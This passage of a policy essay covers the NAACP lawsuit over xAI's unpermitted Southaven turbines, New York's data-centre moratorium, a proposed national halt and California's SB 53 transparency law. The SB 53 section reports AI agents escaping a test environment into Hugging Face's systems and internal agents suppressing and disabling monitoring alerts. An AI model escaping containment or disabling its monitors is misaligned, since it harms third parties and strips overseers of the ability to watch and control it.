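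The NAACP's brief ranks xAI's 27 turbines as by far the largest industrial source of nitrogen oxides in the Memphis area, ahead of a plant that emitted 743 tons. However, this compares the turbines' potential emissions with the plant's actual emissions. The turbines would have to run at about 43% of their potential to match the plant. That is plausible for a data centre that operates day and night, but the brief does not establish it.

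None of these figures measures what people near the plant breathe. The closest estimate comes from a model that xAI's own consultant produced for the permanent plant. It predicted pollution above "significant impact levels", which regulators use to assess permit applications, as far as 20 km from the stacks. The NAACP's lawyers argue that the existing turbines, with several times the potential emissions, must be worse. They are probably right, but ground-level concentrations also depend on stack height and exhaust temperature, so nobody can simply scale up the result. Exceeding a significant impact level doesn't by itself breach an air standard, and Mississippi granted the permit.

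Reuters combined the turbines' potential emissions with data on the people living nearby. It found that the turbines would release pollution near predominantly Black communities with high estimated rates of lung disease. The analysis identifies who is most at risk but does not show how large a dose they receive.

Air monitors in Memphis and in DeSoto County, which includes Southaven, have recorded ozone above the federal standard for several years. The turbines could well be adding to it, because they emit nitrogen oxides, which help form ozone. The size of any contribution cannot be determined from these readings, because the number of high-ozone days in DeSoto County has been rising since 2019, six years before the first turbine arrived in Southaven. Isolating the plant's effect would require readings from the same places before and after August 2025. A permit would have required xAI to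 model the effect first and then monitor it.

### The residents' case and the replies

The nearest homes are half a mile from the Southaven plant and an elementary school is a mile away, according to *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities*, a summary by Earthjustice, the second law group representing the NAACP. A nurse who rents a home within a mile said she wears earplugs at night because of the noise. Stephanie Norvell, who also lives less than a mile away, fears for her health and her husband's because both have survived cancer and have heart conditions. The residents' legal complaint is that xAI exposed them to pollution without the limits and public hearing that the law guarantees. Their statements don't prove that the turbines have made anyone ill, but the complaint doesn't require such proof.

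xAI replied that Mississippi had already treated the turbines as exempt, that the NAACP had no standing to sue, and that private lawsuits under the Clean Air Act are unconstitutional because only the executive branch may enforce federal law. The first point has some force as a matter of fairness, since the company asked the regulator and got a written answer. It is less persuasive as law. A state agency cannot waive a federally enforceable requirement, and xAI kept adding turbines after the EPA's statement in January and the NAACP's notice in February.

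Mississippi's regulator says the turbines comply with state rules. Governor Tate Reeves asked the court to protect "vital state and national interests" and cited about $20 billion of investment by xAI, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's xAI Gets Trump DOJ Backing*. In June 2026, the Department of Justice filed *The United States’ Motion for Intervention and Dismissal*, asking to join the lawsuit as a plaintiff and then to dismiss it. The department argued that the data centre mattered to national security because the Pentagon uses a version of Grok for intelligence and targeting.

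Judge Debra Brown rejected that request on 19 October. She let the government join the case but found that Congress meant to let people sue even when federal and state authorities decline to act. She did not consider the national security concerns relevant, according to Truthout's *Federal Judge Denies Motion by xAI to Dismiss NAACP Lawsuit*. On 30 October she denied xAI's own motion and held that the turbines are not mobile sources under Mississippi's plan, according to The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive*.

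The second ruling removes xAI's main defence, but the NAACP still has to prove its factual claims. At the end of October the judge had not yet decided whether to stop the turbines while the case proceeds. A month later the federal government asked for permission to appeal against the refusal to dismiss the case, as Setty (2026) reported in *Feds Seek Appeal On Bid To End NAACP's XAI Pollution Suit*.

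### Terms that would have changed the outcome

A demand for "air permits for data centres" would add little, because the United States already had that rule. A useful demand would close the gap that xAI used. It would require a permit before any turbine runs, count all the turbines at a site together, and state that turbines are not exempt because they are on trailers or on site only briefly. It would also bar regulators from waiving the permit by letter. A pause on new permits, like New York's for large data centres, would not have stopped xAI's turbines, because the regulator believed they needed no permit.

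Monitoring has to start before construction, with instruments in the exhaust stacks and in the surrounding neighbourhoods, or the dispute over the plant's effect on the air cannot be settled. The data should be public and should include how many turbines are on site and how many are running. Residents of Southaven learned those numbers from aircraft, satellites, a drone and a records request, and the counts were often too low by the time they came out.

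The maximum penalty is $124,426 a day for each violation. Over the 455 days from the arrival of the first turbines to the ruling of 30 October 2026, that comes to about $57 million, or $170 million if the judge upholds all three of the NAACP's claims and penalises each separately. Either sum is less than 1% of the $20 billion investment. If 495 MW of turbines run around the clock, the maximum for one violation adds about one cent per kilowatt-hour. Unless a court treats each turbine as a separate violation, that added cost falls as the company adds turbines. A penalty for each megawatt would at least rise with the size of the plant.

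A court order to switch off the turbines would cost xAI far more than any of these fines, because it would leave Colossus 2 short of power. The NAACP asked for one on 6 May 2026, when Southaven had 33 turbines. The judge had not ruled by the end of October, by which time Southaven had 69. A demand drawn from this case should therefore make the shutdown automatic. A turbine without a permit would stay off until the operator had one, and the company, rather than its neighbours, would have to go to court to change that.

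## New York's pause on large data centres

xAI switched on its turbines in Memphis and Southaven before any regulator had considered a permit for them. New York has intervened at an earlier stage. On 14 July 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul signed Executive Order 62, which stops the state's environmental regulator from processing permits for the largest new data centres. It was the first statewide moratorium on data centres in the United States, and Hochul justified it by their effects on electricity bills, water and air. In Congress, Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a national halt with a wider purpose, which would last until the government had adopted safeguards for AI itself.

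### What the order holds up

By May 2026 developers had asked to connect nearly 12 GW of data centres to New York's grid, and more than 8 GW of that had joined the queue in 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026). The total probably overstates what they will build. Governor Hochul's plans include an insurance pool to protect against "speculative large loads", according to her announcement in EIN Presswire's *Governor Hochul Highlights First Statewide Moratorium on New Hyperscale Data Centers*.

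The order covers any data centre that uses, or could use, 50 MW or more. Davis Polk's *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026) explains that the threshold applies to the combined power use of all buildings on one site or adjoining sites, so a developer cannot avoid it by splitting a campus into smaller halls. Facilities used mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medical care are exempt.

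For the rest, the Department of Environmental Conservation (DEC) must set aside applications for discretionary permits, which officials can refuse or attach conditions to. These permits can cover air pollution, wetlands, water and stormwater, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (2026). The pause applies to new applications and to pending ones that the DEC had not declared complete before 14 July.

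Local governments can still grant zoning and building permits, and the DEC can still grant "ministerial" approvals, which officials must give to anyone who meets fixed conditions. Hodgson Russ' *Governor Hochul Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium in the U.S* gives the example of a project that can register under an existing general permit for water discharges. A 200 MW data centre that needs no other state approval can therefore go ahead. Few projects of that size are likely to qualify, because their generators and cooling water tend to require DEC permits, but developers now have a reason to design projects that don't need those permits.

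Environmental groups in Virginia have asked the state to avoid this gap by pausing both permits and new connections to the grid, as Heckt reports in *In Hanover County, environmental groups rally for statewide data center moratorium*. They made the demand in Hanover County, beside a large data centre under construction that had needed no public hearing or vote. A halt on connections would cover almost any data centre that relies on the public grid, whatever permits it needs, but not one that generates its own power, as xAI has done.

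### What ends the pause

The pause lasts until the Department of Public Service, which works for the state's utility regulator, submits a final "generic environmental impact statement" and its findings. The statement covers a whole class of projects instead of a single one, and must assess how data centres affect energy demand, water, air quality, noise and disadvantaged communities.

Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs data center moratorium executive order* (2026) reported that Hochul announced a pause of "up to one year", but Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the order sets no deadline for the study. If the department has not finished by July 2027, Hochul will have to change the order or let the pause run longer than she promised.

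The utility regulator, the Public Service Commission, published a draft outline of the study on 17 September. Its subjects include electricity costs, water supplies, air quality, noise and public health, according to *New York data center review will examine utility costs* (2026). In November, 24 groups including Earthjustice objected that the study would consider only the effects of new rules for connecting data centres to the grid, not all the effects of the data centres themselves. In their statement, readMedia's *Protect New Yorkers From AI Data Centers!* (2026), they also asked the commission to give the environment and health departments a defined role.

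Earthjustice then complained about the 28 October technical conference, the only one planned for the review. Speakers there assumed that fossil fuels would power the data centres until 2035 or 2040, according to readMedia's *Experts and Advocates Tell Hochul* (2026), and Earthjustice asked for a second conference on renewable energy. Separately, 56 legislators requested more time for public comment and hearings around the state, according to the New York State Senate's *Legislators Urge PSC To Allow More Time For Public Comment* (2026).

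These disputes could affect how long the pause lasts and what follows it. A narrow study is quicker to finish, so permits would resume sooner. National Law Review (2026) explains that agencies will also use the study to evaluate the environmental effects of data centres. Anything it leaves out may therefore be missing from the conditions they impose. The pause would also last longer with a fuller study, which many of the groups asking for that study would welcome.

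### The legislature's broader bill

On 4 June, six weeks before Hochul signed her order, the legislature passed the Responsible Data Center Development Act. Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium* (2026) gives the votes as 44–16 in the Senate and 102–39 in the Assembly. The act (New York State Senate, *Responsible Data Center Development Act*, 2026) would bar the DEC for one year from issuing any permit to a new data centre with a peak demand of 20 MW or more, and would also add permanent rules.

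A 40 MW project falls between the two thresholds. The order does not apply to it, but the Act would delay it and raise its costs.

| For a new 40 MW data centre | Under Executive Order 62 | Under the Act, if it becomes law |
|---|---|---|
| State environmental permits | Available now | None for one year |
| Public hearing | No new requirement | At least one in the host community, three months or more before any permit |
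| Cost of grid upgrades | Regulator is considering new rules | Large data centres pay all the costs of serving them, through separate rates |
| Renewable electricity | No requirement | One-third from 2030, two-thirds from 2035, 90% from 2040 |
| Payments to the host community | Negotiable; state guidance suggests at least $40 million | Compulsory, in an amount the regulator sets |

The $40 million comes from guidance that Hochul's administration published in September. It recommends that local governments seek at least $1 million per megawatt, according to CNA's *New York proposes $1 million per megawatt community investment for data centers*. A town has to negotiate for that sum, and a small town that wants the project may settle for less.

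Davis Polk advised clients in the early stages of a project to consider whether they could restructure it to stay below 50 MW. A company that wants 80 MW could avoid the order by building two 40 MW data centres a few miles apart, but the Act would cover both. The two pauses would treat some real projects the same way. WAMC's *A Plattsburgh man planned a data center in Chateaugay* (2026) describes a stalled 15 MW proposal, too small for either pause, and a 635 MW one in Massena, large enough for both. The 15 MW site would still have to meet the Act's renewable-energy rules, which start at 5 MW.

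Those rules provide for better checks than the EU's label, which relies on operators' own figures. Each data centre would have to prove its renewable share every year through an independent verifier acceptable to the regulator. But the article that sets the required shares contains no penalty for missing them.

The Act is narrower than the order in some respects. It exempts data centres that start construction by the day it takes effect, so each month it goes unsigned gives developers of data centres between 20 and 50 MW more time to start building. It also allows changes to existing permits, which could let some expansions through, whereas the order explicitly covers expansions. DLA Piper says both measures exempt research, education and medical care, but the Senate's text gives the research exemption only to facilities that a public research institution owns or controls. A private university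 with a 20 MW data centre would probably have to wait under the Act but not under the order.

Under the Act, officials could also resume approving data centres before they have the environmental report meant to inform their decisions. The DEC would have 18 months to finish the report, but the ban on permits would last only 12. If Hochul signed on 15 December 2026, permits could resume in December 2027 and the report might not appear until June 2028. The order avoids this by tying the end of the pause to the end of the study.

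In early December the Act was still not law. The official record on 10 November listed it as passed but not signed, according to *Gonzalez renews data center bill push as Rochester discussion brings debate closer* (2026). Dalban (2026), in *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far*, described it on 2 December as "making its way to the governor's desk". Hochul could block it without openly vetoing it, because a bill she receives after the legislature has adjourned fails if she leaves it unsigned for 30 days (Mintz, *New York Legislature Passes First-In-The-Nation Data Center Moratorium, Awaiting Governor’s Signature*, 2026). Hodgson Russ predicted in the summer that she would veto it by the end of the year, since her order had already met part of the demand.

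### Other states, the courts and public opinion

Maine's legislature approved an 18-month moratorium before New York's did, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it in April 2026 (Casper, 2026, *New York Assembly Approves One Year Pause on Large Data Centers*). Hochul's order avoided the risk of a veto because governors can issue orders alone. They can also withdraw them alone, whereas the Act's permanent rules would last until the legislature repealed them.

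Texas is a more surprising case, since it is one of the fastest-growing places for AI data centres and has a Republican governor, Greg Abbott. National Law Review mentions a Texas moratorium of 3 August pending a state audit, but lists it among bans that states are considering or drafting, so it is unclear how much construction it has stopped. CNA reports that in September Abbott told regulators to penalise data centres that do not disclose details of their water use.

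New Mexico may be the next state to pause large data centres. Deb Haaland, the governor-elect, has promised to pause new large projects on her first day in office, and legislators are drafting a moratorium that could last 18 months, according to KRWG's *New Mexico lawmakers draft data center ground rules for 2027 session* (2026). When four legislators proposed a pause in July, colleagues told them it was "dead on arrival". Supporters of a pause now include Nathan Small, an early backer of Project Jupiter, a 1,400-acre campus that will serve Oracle and OpenAI.

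Any of these pauses could end up in court. Davis Wright Tremaine lists several open questions about New York's pause, including whether the governor has the authority to suspend permit processing, whether she has in effect made new regulations without following the required procedure, and whether developers who have already spent heavily have a right to continue. The first two concern Hochul's use of an executive order, so a signed Act would make the pause easier to defend. Local bans can also lead to litigation. In the Finger Lakes, the developer TeraWulf has taken Lansing to court while a ban there advances, although that case concerns records requests.

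Congress could also weaken the states' position by limiting their power to withhold permits, which a pause depends on. On 19 November, residents and environmental groups protested outside the Brooklyn office of Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, against a federal bill to speed up permits. They fear it would limit New York's power to refuse projects that affect water quality or attach conditions to them, according to El Diario NY's *Vecinos de Brooklyn piden a Hakeem Jeffries frenar la reforma* (2026).

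Politicians of both parties have some reason to think restrictions are popular. A Reuters/Ipsos poll found that only one in three Americans approve of the fast pace of data-centre construction, and that most would oppose a data centre in their own community. CNA's report on the poll omits the question wording and sample size, which makes the results hard to interpret. Someone who dislikes the pace may not want a complete halt, and people often oppose large buildings near their homes that they would accept elsewhere.

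The campaign group NYPIRG says Hochul's "overwhelming" re-election in November "proves" that New Yorkers largely oppose the expansion of AI data centres, according to WRVO's *Speakers discuss AI data centers, battery-storage systems at Syracuse event* (2026). The result suggests that the pause did her no great harm. But people choose a governor for many reasons, so one election cannot show what they think about data centres in particular.

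### A national halt tied to AI safeguards

Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026) on 25 March 2026. It would halt the construction and upgrading of AI data centres nationwide, including projects already under way. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced it with him, and her version (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) has the same title and stated purpose.

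Under the Senate bill, a site of any size is an AI data centre if it develops or runs AI models "at scale". A site above 20 MW also qualifies if it can deliver at least 20 kW to a single rack of servers or uses liquid to cool individual components. These features are typical of buildings designed for AI chips, so a large but conventional storage site could fall outside the definition.

Construction could resume only after Congress had passed one or more laws that expressly ended the halt and ensured that:

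- the federal government reviews and approves AI products before their release, to make sure they are safe and effective and do not threaten, among other things, "the future of humanity";
- workers share in the economic gains from AI and robotics, through measures that include preventing job losses;
- new data centres do not raise consumers' electricity bills, harm the environment or receive government subsidies, and do create union jobs;
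- affected communities can approve or reject a new data centre.

The first condition is a strict form of the demand for risk disclosure before release, since a developer would need permission as well as a published report. The other conditions are so broad that opponents could always argue a law had failed to meet them. For example, it is hard to see how any statute could "ensure" that AI displaces no workers.

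The Energy Secretary could subpoena companies and inspect sites, and would have to publish each data centre's energy use, water use and emissions every quarter. This goes much further than the EU's public label. The bill sets no fine for building during the halt, but lets the Secretary make future permits conditional on compliance.

### Whether fewer data centres would make AI safer

A long national halt on new data centres could plausibly slow AI developers, because they need computing power to train and run dangerous models. This is the simplest argument for New York's pause, but a one-year pause in one state would do much less. New York has 132 data centres, according to Casper, while Virginia has more than 400 in operation and about 280 planned or proposed, according to Heckt. Large data centres also take years to plan and build, so withholding a permit in 2026 limits the computing power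 available later in the decade and does not affect models that companies are training now.

New York's 50 MW threshold does not fit the purpose of reducing AI risk either, because it is meant to protect a power grid and a smaller site can still train a frontier model. A site running Nvidia's H100 chips, which are several years old, can perform very roughly 3 × 10^14 useful operations a second for each kilowatt it draws. At that rate, the 40 MW project that falls outside Hochul's order could perform 1.2 × 10^19 operations a second and reach 10^26 operations, California's threshold for a frontier model, in about 96 days. Newer chips would be faster. Limits on size could still constrain the leading developers, who use much larger sites for their biggest models.

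A second argument is that a moratorium would give companies a strong reason to lobby for safeguards. They can now keep building if Congress does nothing, but under Senator Bernie Sanders's bill they could not resume until the safeguards were in place. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Sanders's office, also notes that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause if other companies and countries joined it, and that Dario Amodei of Anthropic was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did. A law binding every company in the United States would meet part of Hassabis's condition without requiring his competitors to volunteer.

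The halt would be hard to get through Congress. A Congress willing to stop AI data centre construction would probably also be willing to require safety approval directly, which would cost the economy less. WRTV's *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026) reported that the bill was unlikely to advance in either chamber. Even if it passed, a later Congress could repeal the halt without adopting any of the safeguards.

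New York has more actual bargaining power because its pause is in place, but Hochul is using it for other purposes. She wants money for the grid, benefits for host communities and an end to sales-tax exemptions for very large data centres. One developer proposes a $19 billion data centre in western New York and is seeking $1.43 billion in exemptions, according to Orleans Hub's *NY puts one-year moratorium on large-scale data centers* (2026). Losing all the exemptions would add about 7.5% to the cost, which might lead a company to choose another state but would be unlikely to stop it from building.

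The strongest practical argument is that data centres bring in people who would not attend a meeting about AI safety. WRVO reported that at an event in Syracuse in November, State Senator Rachel May complained about the noise, energy use and water use of AI data centres and, in the same speech, called AI a "technology that we cannot control". Residents worried about their electricity bills give concerns about controlling AI a much larger audience, and state legislators have responded to these residents faster than Congress has responded to warnings about AI.

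A broad coalition can also settle for less than some of its members want. Micaela Lara Cadena, one of the New Mexico legislators who first proposed a pause, told KRWG that former supporters of Project Jupiter were "co-opting those efforts to dilute them". She was worried about weak rules for data centres, but the danger of such a compromise is greater for anyone whose main concern is AI. A developer can resolve most of the neighbours' complaints by paying for its own grid connection, using clean power and funding a new water system, without making the models it trains any less dangerous.

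Opponents of a state pause argue that companies will build elsewhere. That would still spare New York's electricity customers and rivers the strain, but it would do almost nothing to reduce AI risk, since a model trained in Texas is available in New York the same day. Sanders's bill addresses the objection within the United States by covering every state. It would also ban exports of chips and other computing hardware for AI use to any country without comparable laws. The export ban is a serious response to the risk of companies building abroad, because American companies design most of the leading AI chips, but it is incomplete. China makes its own AI chips, and data centres already built abroad could continue to run.

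The New York Act also includes efficiency goals, which could help AI developers by making computing cheaper, but its rules on grid costs and renewable power would raise the price. The net effect on AI development is uncertain, and probably small compared with the cost of the chips.

The most serious objection is that an environmental permit does not govern how a model behaves. Hochul treats data centres and AI models as separate problems. In her announcement, she assigns regulation of large frontier AI to a new state office for digital safety and leaves the data-centre review to the environmental and utility regulators.

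Sanders responds by making safety approval a condition of lifting the halt, using building permits to secure a rule about models. This would work only if the eventual law were well written, but his wording requires approval only before a product's release. A developer could still train a dangerous model in an existing data centre and use it internally without approval. Campaigners who support a pause because of AI risk would need to add internal deployment to the conditions for ending it.

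## California's duty to publish a risk report by the day of release

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has been in force since 1 January 2026. It requires developers to publish a report on each new frontier model no later than the day they release it, so the report and the model may come out at the same time. This is much less demanding than Senator Sanders's bill, which would make AI companies wait for government approval before a release. SB 53 requires no such approval.

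### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California came close to enacting a stricter law in 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) describes SB 1047 as a regulatory framework meant to prevent catastrophic harm from the most powerful models. According to the Assembly Committee's analysis of SB 1047, the bill covered models that cost at least $100 million in computing power to train, and its duties began before training. It also contained a section on outside audits.

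Eight of California's members of Congress took the unusual step of intervening in the debate, according to Pho (2026) in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Governor Gavin Newsom then vetoed the bill, a decision that Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) attributes to objections from the technology industry. In his own message, Newsom stressed that it was important to get the policy right, and he asked a working group of experts to recommend an approach, according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025).

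The group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) in June 2025 and summed up its approach as "trust but verify". According to Swift (2025) in *California AI report urges 'trust-but-verify' rules for most powerful models*, the group found "systemic opacity in key areas" of AI development and called for more openness about how companies design and train models, and for independent assessment of the harm those models could do. Three weeks later Wiener rewrote SB 53 along these lines and announced the change in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*.

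According to the Assembly Committee, one version of the new bill would have required a yearly outside audit of developers' compliance with their own safety rules, starting in 2030 to give the small auditing industry time to grow. The final law has no such requirement, so it relies more on trust than the experts' slogan suggests. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that industry lobbying had weakened the bill. The Senate approved the final text by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025.

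Developers usually describe a model's tests and limits in a document called a system card or model card. In 2025 several of these documents came late or not at all, and the law responded to that problem. Google made an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March and published a model card about three weeks later. In April OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published its model card in August.

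SB 53 would have ruled out at least some of this. It makes no exception for versions that the developer labels experimental. It also defines a frontier model by the computing power used in training, so a company cannot avoid the duty by calling a model something else. But the public would have trouble catching a company that wrongly claimed to be under the threshold for computing power, because the law does not require developers to publish this figure.

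### What the documents must contain

A large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the statute, lists ten subjects that the framework must address. They include:

- the thresholds the company uses to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk;
- the safeguards it applies when a model reaches one;
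- its use of outside assessors;
- its protection of unreleased model weights, the numbers that determine how a model works, against theft;
- its response to serious incidents;
- the risks of using a model inside the company, including the risk that the model gets around human oversight.

The law requires the company only to describe its "approach" to each subject. It does not set any thresholds or specify how strong a safeguard must be. A framework stating that the company seldom uses outside assessors would arguably satisfy the third item. The company must review the framework at least once a year.

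Each transparency report covers a single model. Every frontier developer must give its website, a way to contact it, the model's release date, the languages the model supports, the forms of output it produces (such as text or images), its intended uses and any general restrictions on those uses. A large frontier developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, how much outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took to follow its framework.

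A frontier developer with revenue of $500 million or less can therefore publish a complete report that does not mention danger. The law's penalties also apply only to large frontier developers, so a smaller one faces no fine under SB 53 for failing to publish the required report, though the Attorney General could probably use a more general law against it.

The larger companies need only publish "summaries" of their tests, so readers are entitled to each company's account but not to the test data. A company could also lawfully report that it used no outside evaluators, provided this was true and its framework didn't promise otherwise.

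Developers may redact what they must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the full version for five years. No official approves the redactions in advance, but the five-year rule preserves evidence that an investigator could demand later.

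A developer must also publish a new report when it substantially modifies an existing model. The developer's own framework sets out how it decides whether a change is substantial. Because AI companies update their products often, this gives them considerable discretion over how many reports they write.

### A report with no waiting period

The statute requires publication "before, or concurrently with" deployment. If a company finishes a model on 1 March, uses it for its own research and releases it on 1 June, the public report is due on 1 June. If a biologist reads the report that afternoon and spots a flaw in the company's test for weapons risk, the model may already have millions of users. The company can still add a safeguard or withdraw the model if it runs only on the company's own servers, but it cannot take back model weights that people have downloaded.

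Changes to the framework can be published even later. If the company loosened its rules on 1 June to allow the release, it would have until 1 July to publish the new version with a justification. The report on the model might reveal the change sooner, because it would have to summarise the steps taken under the framework, but the law doesn't guarantee this.

Under a waiting period, companies would lose time to competitors, including foreign ones, and a detailed description of a model's hacking ability might attract thieves before the safeguards were ready. The delay would be easier to justify for a new generation of models than for a small update. But a report that appears on release day can inform only decisions made after the release. The EU, by contrast, requires companies to send a report to its regulator before release, although the public does not see it.

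### Risks inside the company

California's law covers internal deployment, but it keeps the risk information from the public. A large frontier developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of frontier models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The office normally deals with disasters such as earthquakes and wildfires. It must limit access to staff who need the summaries, which are exempt from public records requests. The statute does not require the office to evaluate the summaries, and it does not specify how the office should respond to an alarming one.

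Developers must also report a "critical safety incident" to the office within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. Members of the public can file reports too. Four kinds of event count:

- someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or injury results;
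- a catastrophic risk, as the law defines it, becomes reality and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, and not in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

In July 2026, six months after SB 53 took effect, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face. This was close to what people had in mind when they worried about losing control of AI. According to Pho, the state nevertheless said that the incident did not meet the law's reporting threshold. The law's wording helps explain why. Nobody was reported hurt, and the damage was evidently far below $1 billion. Only the rule on deception could plausibly have applied, and breaking through a technical barrier does not necessarily deceive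 the people who built it.

OpenAI later reported, in October, that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). This resembles the fourth kind of incident, but the developer initially decides whether an event shows "materially increased catastrophic risk", and incident reports are confidential. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual summary for the governor and the legislature that combines the incidents and omits the companies' names.

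Wiener told Pho that Newsom should have accepted the original bill. OpenAI instead proposed an amendment on 22 August that would require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. It also asked for stronger protection against models that get around a developer's internal security, as Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reported. The conduct described in the proposal closely matches the Hugging Face attack, and the proposal does not depend on deaths or a set amount of damage. But it would need to require a report as well as monitoring to close the gap in the law.

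Engadget called OpenAI's position a surprising reversal because the company had opposed "the bill" in 2024. That bill was SB 1047, since Wiener did not introduce SB 53 until January 2025. Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados* reports that OpenAI's August 2025 letter to Newsom asked for state rules to match federal and international ones and did not name SB 53. The article describes the new position as a change of emphasis, which seems fairer.

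### GPT-5.3-Codex and the first complaint

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on 5 February 2026. It was one of the first major releases under the new law and the first to lead to a public accusation that a company had broken that law. Nolan (2026) set out both sides in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*.

OpenAI published its safety report with the model, so it met the deadline. The four additional summaries are a better test than the seven descriptive items that every developer must supply, such as the release date and intended uses, because those items require no judgement about safety.

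| Summary required by law | OpenAI's disclosure on GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|
| Assessments of catastrophic risk | It assessed the model's hacking ability and its "long-range autonomy", meaning its ability to work independently for long periods |
| Results | "High" risk in cybersecurity, the first OpenAI model to reach that level; no long-range autonomy shown |
| Part played by outside evaluators | For the finding on autonomy, it cited the judgement of its own experts, including its Safety Advisory Group |
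| Other steps under the framework | It completed its testing and governance process but considered the extra safeguards against misalignment unnecessary |

The last row is in dispute, although on paper this looks like compliance. OpenAI's framework calls for special safeguards when a model poses a high cybersecurity risk, to stop it from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, said OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards.

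OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, which it said required the safeguards only if high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. It said its tests had not found such autonomy, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure it and relied on substitute tests. The company also conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had used the safety report to clarify it.

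The Midas Project replied that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had already topped global rankings for completing tasks autonomously. It argued that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, said the documents did not look ambiguous to him.

The argument about timing is the most convincing part of the complaint. A reader who checked the framework on 4 February could not have known that OpenAI would interpret the rule so narrowly, because OpenAI published the clarification with the model. The argument about autonomy is weaker as a legal claim, since success in a benchmark doesn't establish that a model has reached whatever level the company meant in its framework. The attack on Hugging Face five months later involved different models, so it doesn't settle the question either, but it does show why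 someone would want those safeguards in place before a capable hacking model was deployed.

A misleading statement about compliance is lawful if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances, but a company that fails to follow its framework has no such defence. Good faith would therefore not protect OpenAI if a court adopted the Midas Project's reading.

As far as public reports show, no one has asked a court to decide which reading is correct. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty, and his office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny an investigation.

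### Penalties and the November lawsuit

A large frontier developer can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it fails to publish a required document, makes a prohibited false statement, fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework. For the smallest company in that category, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue, and for the leading developers it is a far smaller share. The statute does not specify how to count violations that continue for weeks. Nolan reported that penalties could run into millions of dollars, depending on the severity and duration of the breach, but this would require a court to find more than one violation.

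California relied on older and broader laws when it sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack on 16 November 2026. Attorney General Rob Bonta had served a subpoena at the end of September as part of a formal investigation announced the month before, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). His complaint accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and violating the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices.

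IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the state is seeking $2,500 per violation from each defendant. The complaint alleges that OpenAI told the Attorney General's office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the total would be $400,000, less than the maximum for a single breach of SB 53. The court could count violations differently, for example by treating every misleading statement as one.

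The state also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged misconduct and a judge to order changes in how the company works. SB 53's penalty section provides for neither, so money may not be the main reason the state chose these laws. A company that could afford the fine could keep violating SB 53, whereas an injunction would require it to stop.

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit appeared to single out the company for a problem that every major AI developer had identified. He said OpenAI had made an extensive and transparent effort to deal with it, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reported Bonta's office as saying that nobody knew the full extent of the problem because OpenAI had not answered the office's detailed questions. No court has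 ruled on the allegations. If Bonta is right about the unanswered questions, ten months of mandatory disclosure had not given the state's lawyers the information they needed.

The lawsuit at least suggests that California is willing to act against companies it depends on. The Los Angeles Times cites a finding that the state attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, about half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, which helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus. According to Jenner & Block, Bonta's office said in 2025 that it would hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists". The office will need them to judge whether a company has followed a technical framework.

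### How much companies disclose

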